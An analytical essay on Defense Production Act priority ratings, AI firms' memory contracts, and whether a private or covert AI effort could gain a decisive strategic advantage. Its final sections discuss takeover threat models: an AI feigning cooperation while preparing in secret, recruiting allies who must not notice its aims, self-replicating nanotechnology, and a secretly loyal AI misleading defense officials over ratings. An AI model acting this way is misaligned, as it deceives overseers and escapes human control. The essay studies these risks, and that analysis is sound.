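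The next day, about an hour before the department's deadline for Anthropic to agree, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label later that day. They did not use the Act, so its reach remained untested.

The legal dispute would have depended largely on what the government was ordering. If it had wanted the same Claude that other customers buy, only sooner, Title I would have fit fairly well. But Anthropic could have argued that a version without the restrictions was a product it did not supply, or that the restrictions were among its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that the model was the same and that a supplier cannot use its terms to defeat a defense order. The government would probably have had a harder time if it had needed Anthropic to retrain the model, because that looks more like ordering a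 new product than getting priority for an existing one.

The federal government has supported the physical side of AI mainly with money. In 2023 Biden used Title III to support production of printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging, the step that connects finished chips to each other and to a board. In April 2026 Trump made five determinations under Title III, covering grid equipment and its supply chains, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, petroleum, and coal and baseload power.

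Data centers, like other large users of power, could benefit from some of this because they need transformers and electricity. The spending has been broad. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

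None of these determinations moves a data center's transformer up a manufacturer's schedule, which would take a rated order or a directive. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 account of recent uses mentions no ratings for AI chips, power equipment or data centers. Some may still exist, since agencies do not normally publish their rated orders, and a military AI contract could carry a routine DO rating without attracting notice.

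### What a private company can obtain

A private company can place rated orders only to fill a rated order it has received, or with specific permission from the government.

Suppose an AI company has a DO-rated contract to deliver 100 servers to the Air Force. It must pass the rating on to the makers of the servers' chips and power supplies. It cannot use the rating to buy 10,000 more chips for its own data center, or to get the chips sooner than the contract requires. If it needs production equipment to do the Air Force's work, it has to ask for a separate rating.

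A company requests "special priorities assistance" on a Commerce Department form, normally through the agency whose program it is working on. It must identify the item, the supplier, the delivery date it needs and what it has already done to solve the problem. Officials can then press the supplier, arrange a compromise between customers, grant a rating or issue a directive. The Manhattan District's request form required similar information, but the District's own office in Washington could approve the request.

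A company without a government contract needs an agency to decide that its project serves national defense. In January 2001, for example, during California's electricity crisis, gas suppliers threatened to cut off the utility Pacific Gas and Electric because they feared it could not pay. The utility had no power to order them to continue, but President Clinton used the Act, along with a natural gas law, to make the suppliers keep selling. President George W. Bush continued the order until early February. Both administrations thought a shutdown would endanger the public.

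Companies can also seek Title III money. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The deal made the government the company's largest shareholder.

A company that relies on a sponsor therefore loses some independence and secrecy. An AI company seeking a rating for electrical transformers would have to tell officials what it was building and persuade them that its project mattered more than the orders it would delay. The officials could refuse, or withdraw the rating later, as the White House did with three vaccines in 2021.

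## Whether building advanced AI requires government priority powers

An AI company has little reason to seek a priority rating if it can outbid a factory's other customers. In 1943 a manufacturer could not lawfully move the Manhattan Project's order up for a higher price. A manufacturer today usually can, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies paid for earlier delivery on a very large scale.

AI developers need advanced processors, memory chips, generating equipment, grid connections, and electricians and other skilled workers. Money can get some of these much faster than others. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) point out that xAI built its Colossus computing site in just over four months, when even 16 months would usually be very impressive. But they also cite an earlier Epoch estimate that a power plant of more than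 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. The builders of K-25 had to ask a government board before raising electricians' pay. A company today can raise it without asking, though it will mostly be hiring electricians away from other construction jobs.

### How AI companies secured memory

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the memory business. They make DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. The market research firm IDC (2025) reported that the big makers had shifted production from the ordinary memory in phones and PCs to the kinds that AI data centers use.

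The largest customers then reserved much of that production years ahead. *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company's old "long-term" agreements lasted only 12 months and were little more than a handshake. Most of the new ones run to the end of 2030. Customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they don't take delivery, and the contracts have no exit clause.

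Micron had signed 16 of these agreements by June 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that they guarantee the company at least $100 billion in revenue, backed by about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay). The deposits are a guarantee and not an extra charge because, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, Micron returns them on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract.

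Customers pay the extra charge as part of the price. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a price ceiling close to what DRAM cost in the spring of 2026, and a price floor that would still give Micron a better profit margin than the best quarter of any earlier boom. Customers accepted this because they feared paying even more later or getting no memory.

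Samsung had signed five-year memory agreements with five large data-center customers by July and was close to signing with five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix had agreements with 14 major customers by October. Memory makers are committing up to 70 percent of their capacity to such agreements, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026).

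IDC's estimate for the whole market is lower. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on 3 December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. Some of those agreements are with buyers outside AI (nine of Micron's 16 are with smaller customers from the car industry), so the usual headline version, "AI takes half the memory," is not quite what IDC measured. But IDC does name AI data centers as the main cause of the shortage.

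### Who went without

Phone makers shipped 22 percent fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026. In 2027, it expects phone shipments to fall another 12.6 percent, to 953 million, and PC shipments another 11.2 percent. It doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028.

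The loss falls almost entirely on cheap phones. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the whole market's decline of 314 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, partly because some phones would go up in price from, say, $190 to $220. IDC also expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8 percent in 2027, compared with 15.8 percent for Android phones.

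Smaller memory companies are struggling too. Apacer, which buys DRAM chips and assembles them into modules, expects supply to module makers to fall by more than 70 percent in 2027. Uko (2026), in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*, reports that Apacer has stockpiled $383 million worth of memory and raised another $124 million to secure more. Stockpiling is sensible for Apacer but makes the shortage worse for everyone else, much as hoarding did in 1941 and 1942.

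AI companies have therefore diverted production on a scale that the Manhattan Project never approached, and they did it without a priority rating. Their position in the memory market is closer to the wartime Navy's than to the bomb project's. An admiral could match any bid for a valve because he had public money, whereas AI companies are often bidding for memory chips against people who want a $150 phone.

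### How a purchase differs from a priority rating

A long-term contract and a priority rating can both put one customer's order ahead of another's, but they divide costs and control differently.

| | Wartime priority rating | Long-term memory contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The buyer pays the usual price, and delayed customers bear the cost of waiting | The buyer pays a high price, and so do other buyers of memory |
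| Who is displaced | Lower-rated customers of the same factory | Customers who cannot afford the new price |
| Who may refuse | In most cases, nobody | Either side, until they sign |
| Who can reverse it | The government | The two companies together, or a government with power over the factory |

A manufacturer does far better under a contract than under a priority rating. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Some of the memory makers' profits pay for new factories. In June, Micron projected $45 billion of investment for fiscal 2027 and expected its first new Idaho plant to start production in mid-2027. A priority rating could only have reallocated the output of existing plants.

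Contracts also work across borders. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can order Micron's Idaho plants to fill a rated order first, but it cannot compel a Samsung factory in South Korea to do the same. A project that depends on foreign chips may be able to secure them from more suppliers through ordinary contracts than through the Act.

The rating is better in an emergency. Suppose an AI company discovers in December 2026 that it needs twice as much memory by March. The makers have promised much of their output to other customers until 2030, and those customers may not want to sell. In 1944, a AAA rating or a directive would have solved such a shortage within days. The Manhattan District needed this help constantly because it ordered unusual parts at the last minute. AI companies mostly buy standard products in enormous quantities, so they can plan further ahead. They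 can also rent computers from a cloud company that ordered early.

An AI company does not need priority powers to get its chips, but the government could use those powers to delay its orders. An American factory would put a rated military order ahead of the company's unrated contract.

### What money does not secure

A company cannot get a building permit by bidding more, and a buyer in China may need an American export license for the most advanced AI chips, however much it offers. Local consent has also become harder to get.

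On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They went against the industry in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

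Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that groups funded by the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections but achieved little, and that several of the Ohio bans passed with more than 70 percent of the vote.

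These votes closed only particular towns to new data centers, and some of the Illinois measures were advisory. A company can still build in the next county, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centers. Statewide action would matter much more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, and during the campaign the incoming governor of Texas called for a pause until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, after a fight over data centers' effect on electricity bills. If several large states halted construction at the same time, AI companies would have trouble quickly building enough elsewhere to compensate.

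A priority rating would not solve this problem, because it ranks orders for goods and services and does not overrule a zoning law. The government used its power to take land for the Manhattan Project's sites and made the people living there move. Government backing does not guarantee local consent today. Residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, have been fighting a data center that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the successor to the laboratory that designed the bomb.

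### The case for a national AI project

Some people want the government to run a project to build advanced AI, as it did for the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The forecasting question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* quotes his expectation that officials would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project would be under way "by late 26/27/28." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He also predicted that the project would move a few hundred researchers to a secure location and use a trillion-dollar computing cluster. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI its top recommendation.

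Aschenbrenner argued for a national project mainly on grounds of security and control. He did not think private laboratories could protect their work from foreign spies, or that a start-up should control something so powerful. Those may be good reasons, but they do not imply that a private project would run short of parts.

Berg and Ho make a more direct case about supply. They imagined a project that pooled private computing resources and spent up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo moon program at its peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. This estimate falls between the 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> they calculated from the budget and the roughly 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> they calculated from the number of chips Nvidia was likely to sell.

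The second method implied the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Berg and Ho calculated that this much computing power would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Their estimate assumes much more efficient chips. At the rate they give for current H100 servers, 27 million H100s would use about 38 gigawatts. They thought a national project could find the power by concentrating new gas plants in one place, using the Defense Production Act to get its orders filled first and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The Act still allows the government to prioritize orders, but it no longer allows requisitioning.

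The estimate dates from July 2025, and events since then have weakened the argument that AI needs a national project because of its scale. SK Hynix took in more than $75 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $300 billion. Bank of America's analyst Vivek Arya estimates that memory makes up roughly 35 percent of spending on AI infrastructure. If only a third of SK Hynix's sales came from AI data centers, that one company's sales would imply total spending of nearly $290 billion a year. This rough calculation covers the whole world, but it suggests that companies are already spending on the scale of Apollo without a government program.

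Higher prices also mean that $244 billion buys less than Berg and Ho expected. They assumed that computing power per dollar would improve by 30 percent a year, but Micron's DRAM prices rose by about 60 percent in a single quarter of 2026. Berg and Ho had warned that a national project might push prices up, and private demand has already done so.

The lead such a project would gain has probably shrunk too. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If that growth continued, a run 400 times larger would arrive in early 2029. The national project would then be a little over a year ahead of the trend, rather than the two years Berg and Ho estimated. Epoch's range of four- to sixfold annual growth gives a lead of about 10 to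 22 months.

A project starting in December 2026 would have only a year to reach the 2027 date, so it would mostly have to use computers that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimated that combining these would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which they thought was worth about a year of progress. This is the best argument that the state could do something a rich company could not, since no company can make its competitors hand over their machines. But a priority rating can only redirect the next shipment of chips, not the chips already in a rival's data center. Moving those would take a purchase, an agreement or a new law.

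### The case against one

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued against a national project. They expected that if the United States started building a system that could dominate China, China would try to sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centers if necessary. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought that governments should recognize it instead of racing.

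Their argument depends on what rivals fear, so it also applies to private projects. If China's leaders expected an American company's AI to end up serving the American government, they would have much the same reason to attack the company. A national project would make that expectation much stronger, and announcing the project would remove any doubt.

It is also unclear when a rival would act. China could see an enormous data center being built without knowing whether the system inside was close to being dangerous. It would risk a war over an ordinary commercial service if it acted early, but might be too late if it waited. The threat of sabotage is therefore a reason for caution, but it is probably less dependable than the nuclear deterrence it resembles. Either way, it is an objection to a government running such a project and does not show that building advanced AI requires government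 powers.

### Tolerated projects and hidden ones

All of the buying described so far took place openly. The government knew about it, courts would enforce the contracts, and utilities and local officials knew where the buildings were. A private project like this needs the government to tolerate it, even if it never requests a priority rating.

A project hidden from the state would find it much harder to buy chips. Memory makers now sell a large part of their output to a few customers under contracts worth billions of dollars. SK Hynix has 14 major customers, and word of a new buyer on that scale would spread throughout the industry. If a supplier failed to deliver, a secret customer could not easily sue without explaining what the chips were for.

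Electricity use is at least as hard to hide. A 7.4-gigawatt site would use about as much power as the world's largest nuclear plant can produce. The utility would have to plan for it years in advance, and satellites could photograph the power lines, substations and cooling equipment. The Manhattan District hid the purpose of Oak Ridge from most of the country, but it needed the help of the government's leaders to do so.

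The purpose of a large site is easier to hide than the site itself. Officials may know how much power a company's data center uses but not what the company is training there, especially now that the 2023 reporting order is no longer in force. A company that misled the government about its training would still need the government to tolerate its business. A known company that hides what it is training is a more realistic possibility than a leading AI laboratory that nobody has heard of.

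### Whether falling computing needs change this

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI has estimated that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, with a range from a half to a sixth. If that continues, a project too small to be noticed could eventually train a system that once needed an enormous site.

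The national project's run would use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations at the end of 2027. By mid-2033, about five and a half years later, Epoch's central rate would reduce the computing needed for the same result to the amount used for Grok 4. That would happen by early 2031 at the fastest rate in the range and by 2036 at the slowest. Grok 4 itself required a large, well-known computing site, so an inconspicuous project would have to wait longer.

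The leaders benefit from the same improvements, and so far they have used them to train better models while increasing their computing about fivefold a year. A small project could match what the leaders had built several years earlier, but on these trends it would not catch up with them. It would also need chips to run its system after training, and running many copies at once can take a lot of computing.

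A hidden group could be an exception to this pattern if it found a much better method and kept it secret. The trend estimates don't show how likely that is, because they average over discoveries that mostly became public. Such a group would have little need for government priority, since it would not be placing orders that a priority rating could speed up.

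## Whether an advanced AI would need command of industry to build a decisive technology

A hidden group that found a far better way to build AI might not need an enormous computing site, but it would still have to turn its AI into power over everyone else. Some people think it would get stuck there, because it could not command factories as the Manhattan Project did. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

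1. A technology that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage takes large-scale industry to build.
2. The factories, machines and workers that could build it quickly are already busy, so the project must take them from other users.
3. Only a state can take them quickly.
4. A private company or a covert AI effort does not have a state's authority.
5. Therefore such an effort cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and unnoticed.

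The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, his book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He meant a lead in power over rivals large enough for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book. A better weapon or control of one market would not be enough.

Even if the argument is sound, a private effort might still gain such a lead slowly, or openly if the government let it continue. A reasonable standard for "quickly" is the bomb's timeline of a little over three years, from Bush's proposal in June 1942 to its use in August 1945.

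### What the Manhattan Project supports

The Manhattan Project supports the premise about busy factories most strongly, because it displaced other customers at firms such as Duriron and Thordarson. It also supports the premise about large-scale industry, but only for one weapon and the methods of the time.

The Manhattan Project gives less support to the claim that only a state can take industrial capacity quickly, because the government had barred manufacturers from selling earlier delivery to the highest bidder. The project was also part of the state, so it doesn't show how far a private group could get.

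It is also unclear whether the bomb gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online analysis, estimates that firebombing cost roughly $10,000 per death and that an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. At that rate, killing as many people by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion. The project had spent about $2 billion and made only a few bombs by the end of the war, so the cost per death was about the same for both methods. By 1950 the country had more than 100 bombs, and atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

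The same analysis treats a four-year lead in nuclear weapons as decisive. *Are you really in a race?* dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, which gave the United States a lead of almost exactly that length. Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about how useful the lead was. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that a small group inside the project would have found it hard to dominate anyone.

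If the doubters are right, the first bombs were not enough, and the United States needed a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. That would have taken more industry and time than the Manhattan Project. An AI effort could also need more industry and time after building a working prototype.

### A design that needs less industry

An AI might find a design that needs far less industry than anything people would have built. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists technology research among six abilities that Bostrom thought could help an AI take control of the world. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and then acts openly.

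Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe what such a technology might be in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside algae, ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use ribosomes to make proteins that handle other materials, then use those proteins to make smaller and more precise tools, until it could place individual atoms where it wanted.

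Machines built this way could use much stronger materials than protein. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what such machines could do. Tiny factories of this kind could run on sunlight, take their raw materials from the air and double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of them would become about a metric ton in 20 hours. A project with this technology would need a laboratory to start, but it wouldn't need pump makers or a priority rating. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of only months might be enough to destroy all competitors.

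Their best guess is that an early superhuman AI could build it, because they think the problem is mostly one of thinking, but they do not claim to have shown this. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another part of the supplement, they call the particular technologies in their book's final scenario speculative and say that their case for the danger of AI does not depend on nanotechnology.

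The main difficulty is that someone would have to build the first of these machines and test them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that tests would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

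They answer that an AI could also shorten the time spent on testing. It could replace some tests with simulation, run others in parallel, or find the answer in earlier observations. It might order a single bacterium that could produce many drugs, instead of asking a laboratory to make them one by one. They point to the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years. It finished two years early, after mapping most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment.

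That example supports their argument less than they suggest. The project took about 13 percent less time than planned, and it went so fast at the end because people had spent the earlier years improving the methods. A much more intelligent team might have found those methods sooner, but we can't tell from the project how much sooner. The engineers working on K-25's barrier had a similar problem, because they knew what it had to do but not how to make it.

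Very few people have estimated what it would take to build and test a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a method. A researcher would define one technology precisely, specify the number of AIs, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimate the time and resources they would need. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, people would at least know which further abilities to argue about.

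Epoch AI gives two examples of people who worked out a technology long before anyone built it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. The writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead on communications satellites. These cases give some hope of working out what an AI could build, but they also show that a correct idea can be decades from a working machine. A large number of AIs would presumably have moved faster than the few people who worked on rockets in 1903.

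The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet earlier animals had nothing like human power over the world.

The argument also has a gap, because its first premise is about a decisive technology but its conclusion covers any decisive advantage. An AI might gain such an advantage without building anything new, for example through hacking or social manipulation, two of Bostrom's six abilities. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* suggests that AIs no smarter than people could be dangerous if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

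Grace's reading group discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined the discussion, thought this made the comparison better, because an AI could also recruit allies and advise one side in a human war. That would let it use other people's factories and armies, though it would have to keep those allies from realizing what it was doing.

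### Success in mathematics and success in manufacturing

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that AI could become a very good designer, but it provides less evidence about AI's ability to build. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots trained with similar methods could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is real progress in robotics, but these tasks are far simpler than the work of the machinists at the Hawley plant.

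One reason for the difference is that a computer can check a formal proof line by line, or run a program thousands of times a day, and copying either costs almost nothing. To test a new pump, someone has to cast it, machine it and run it until it fails, and a second pump costs nearly as much as the first.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and that the main problem is probably their limited intelligence. If so, better AI would quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that needs a new elbow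 motor every week would cost too much to run.

Binder's view is closer to Cotra's. He points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. This is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work under intelligent control, but it does not address Lee's worry about repairs.

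### Factories that build more factories

Automated industry might build its own capacity instead of taking it from others. Today a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it. If AI could run robots that build factories and more robots, industry could keep expanding without new workers.

Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He applied a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the industries could all expand together with robots in place of workers. He found that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

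He assumed no new technology, so better production methods could make growth faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider much faster growth. They discuss three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. They consider the case for industry eventually doubling every week, and ask whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

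The main difficulty for a private or covert project is getting started. Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that already has many robots, but today there are few, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. He expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, raising prices. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

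If an automated company started with a thousandth of a country's industrial capacity and doubled it every year while everyone else stood still, it would take ten years to match the rest of the country. If the others automated at the same rate, it would never catch up. Binder calculates that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production, which could well be decisive in a war. But his calculation is about a country rather than a company, and a country's government would know about its own factories.

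Growth of this kind would also depend on existing suppliers for some time. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answered that companies have strong reasons to train AI on this work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

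Binder argues that if one task in 20 could not be automated, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This works for a whole economy that can retrain and move its people, but less well for a company that needs one experienced technician at one chip factory. Lee makes a similar point about mines and telephone lines, where someone has to be on site for the small part of the job that a robot cannot do.

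Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to maintain and expand its own industry without people. Lee puts the chance of this at less than 10 percent within 20 years. Both forecasts concern complete independence from human labor, but a project to build a decisive technology might not need that. An AI with money could pay people to do what its robots could not, and Lee agrees that AI directing human workers could come a decade or more before full automation.

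*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds very rapid growth plausible but argues against being highly confident of it. Physical bottlenecks in production are among the main questions it leaves open. An online essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, is more optimistic about speed, and suggests that an AI might build its first robotic industry in about a year. Its writer thinks chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that an industry growing toward the size of the world economy would be hard to hide from other countries, which could attack it while it was still small.

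The possibility of automated factories is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a project must take industry from other users, but a weaker objection to the conclusion drawn from it, because the factories' early growth would probably be slow or visible, and quite possibly both.

### Buying the capacity

AI companies have already shown that money can redirect a lot of scarce production in peacetime. An advanced AI could make its owners much richer, letting them outbid more customers for more kinds of equipment.

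Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's discussion, considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If AI made the team 1,000 times as productive, its output would be worth about $1 trillion, and he thought it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce a modest fraction of the world's output. These figures give some idea of how far an ordinary rich company is from dominating by wealth alone, though a project that could buy one decisive weapon would not have to outproduce the world.

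Christiano also thought that a company approaching such dominance would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. Participants in *Superintelligence 8* had a similar argument about an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading shares. One feared what its owners could do with the money. Another expected governments to shut down electronic trading rather than let a single trader become that powerful.

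Purchases also leave traces. A secret buyer could probably collect laboratory supplies or ordinary motors in small lots, as the Manhattan District did with stainless steel. It could not do this with a large order for a specialized machine that only one company makes. The maker would want to know whether the design was safe to build, who would install it and whether the buyer would order more.

Money is therefore least useful to a covert project in a hurry, which is the kind the argument is mainly about.

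### Gaining a government's help, or control of it

An AI company could get a state's authority by persuading the state to share it. Officials who thought a rival country was close to a decisive technology might give the company priority ratings, land and protection. The state would then know about the effort and take part in it, though the rest of the world might still not know.

More troublingly, someone could use AI to take over the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty and sell them to the government. A few people might also have sole access to AI that was better than any expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons.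 Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters.

Suppose the Defense Department used a company's AI to review requests for DX ratings, and the AI was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. It could recommend a DX rating for parts the executive wanted and say they were for a missile program. The secretary would still have to approve the rating, but might see no reason to refuse. The executive could then exploit the kind of trust that wartime officials placed in Lieutenant Colonel Johnson.

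Of the replies to this argument, this is probably the hardest to answer, because it turns the state's power to command industry into an advantage for the private group. But it assumes that the government has already handed important decisions to AI. Until then, a plotter needs other people's help. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even today's dictators depend on others to keep them in power, and any of those people might refuse an order or report it.

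Davidson describes another route in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview about the report. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, but it would still need to get factories to manufacture them.

A government that noticed any of this could act first. Binder reports that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Export controls are much milder than seizing a company, but the case shows that officials can act quickly against a model they consider dangerous. Officials could also use priority ratings to delay the company's purchases.

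How widely AI spreads also matters, though it could help either side. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that rivals will catch up quickly, so one group would find it hard to keep such abilities to itself. But it also predicts that smaller groups could then disrupt a government at a critical moment.

Control of one government would not be a decisive advantage either, because other countries would remain. The government also does not have to be American. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and that some country would eventually allow it. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in expanding industry quickly. A company that the US government refused to help might find another government more willing, if it could move its people and computers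 abroad.

### What one wartime project can show

The Manhattan Project is consistent with the premise that only a state can take command of industry quickly, but one example cannot establish a claim about every project. A single private project that quickly got scarce, specialized equipment without state power would refute the premise.

The Manhattan Project is also an unusual example. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* calls it a near-miraculous achievement that went from tabletop experiments in 1939 to a whole weapons production system by late summer 1945. The paper criticizes how people now invoke the project for everything from cancer to solar power. People remember it because it was enormous and it worked. Looking only at such projects would make it seem that important technologies always need enormous projects.

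The Manhattan Project also relied on 1940s methods. K-25 needed its blowers only because it used gaseous diffusion. Most later enrichment plants used gas centrifuges, which take a small fraction of the electricity. This modestly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since a better design greatly reduced what the same task required. But that design took decades of engineering, and a centrifuge plant is still hard to build.

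An AI that could settle a design in simulation might also avoid the late orders that caused much of the project's need for AAA ratings, if its simulations were accurate.

Other differences from the 1940s make a decisive technology harder to build today than the wartime case suggests. A modern AI project depends on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, made with equipment that few people know how to run. A private group might also face a government trying to stop it.

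### Evidence that would change the estimates

People who think the need for industry would slow an AI down should become less confident if AI starts designing complex physical devices that work after one or two tests. A machine with many moving parts, built in an ordinary laboratory from components anyone can buy, would be stronger evidence than a new material. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if much better AI keeps producing designs that fail for reasons nobody could have found without building them. A careful estimate of the kind Epoch AI proposes could also change either side's view, particularly if it covered the first self-replicating machine as well as the finished technology.

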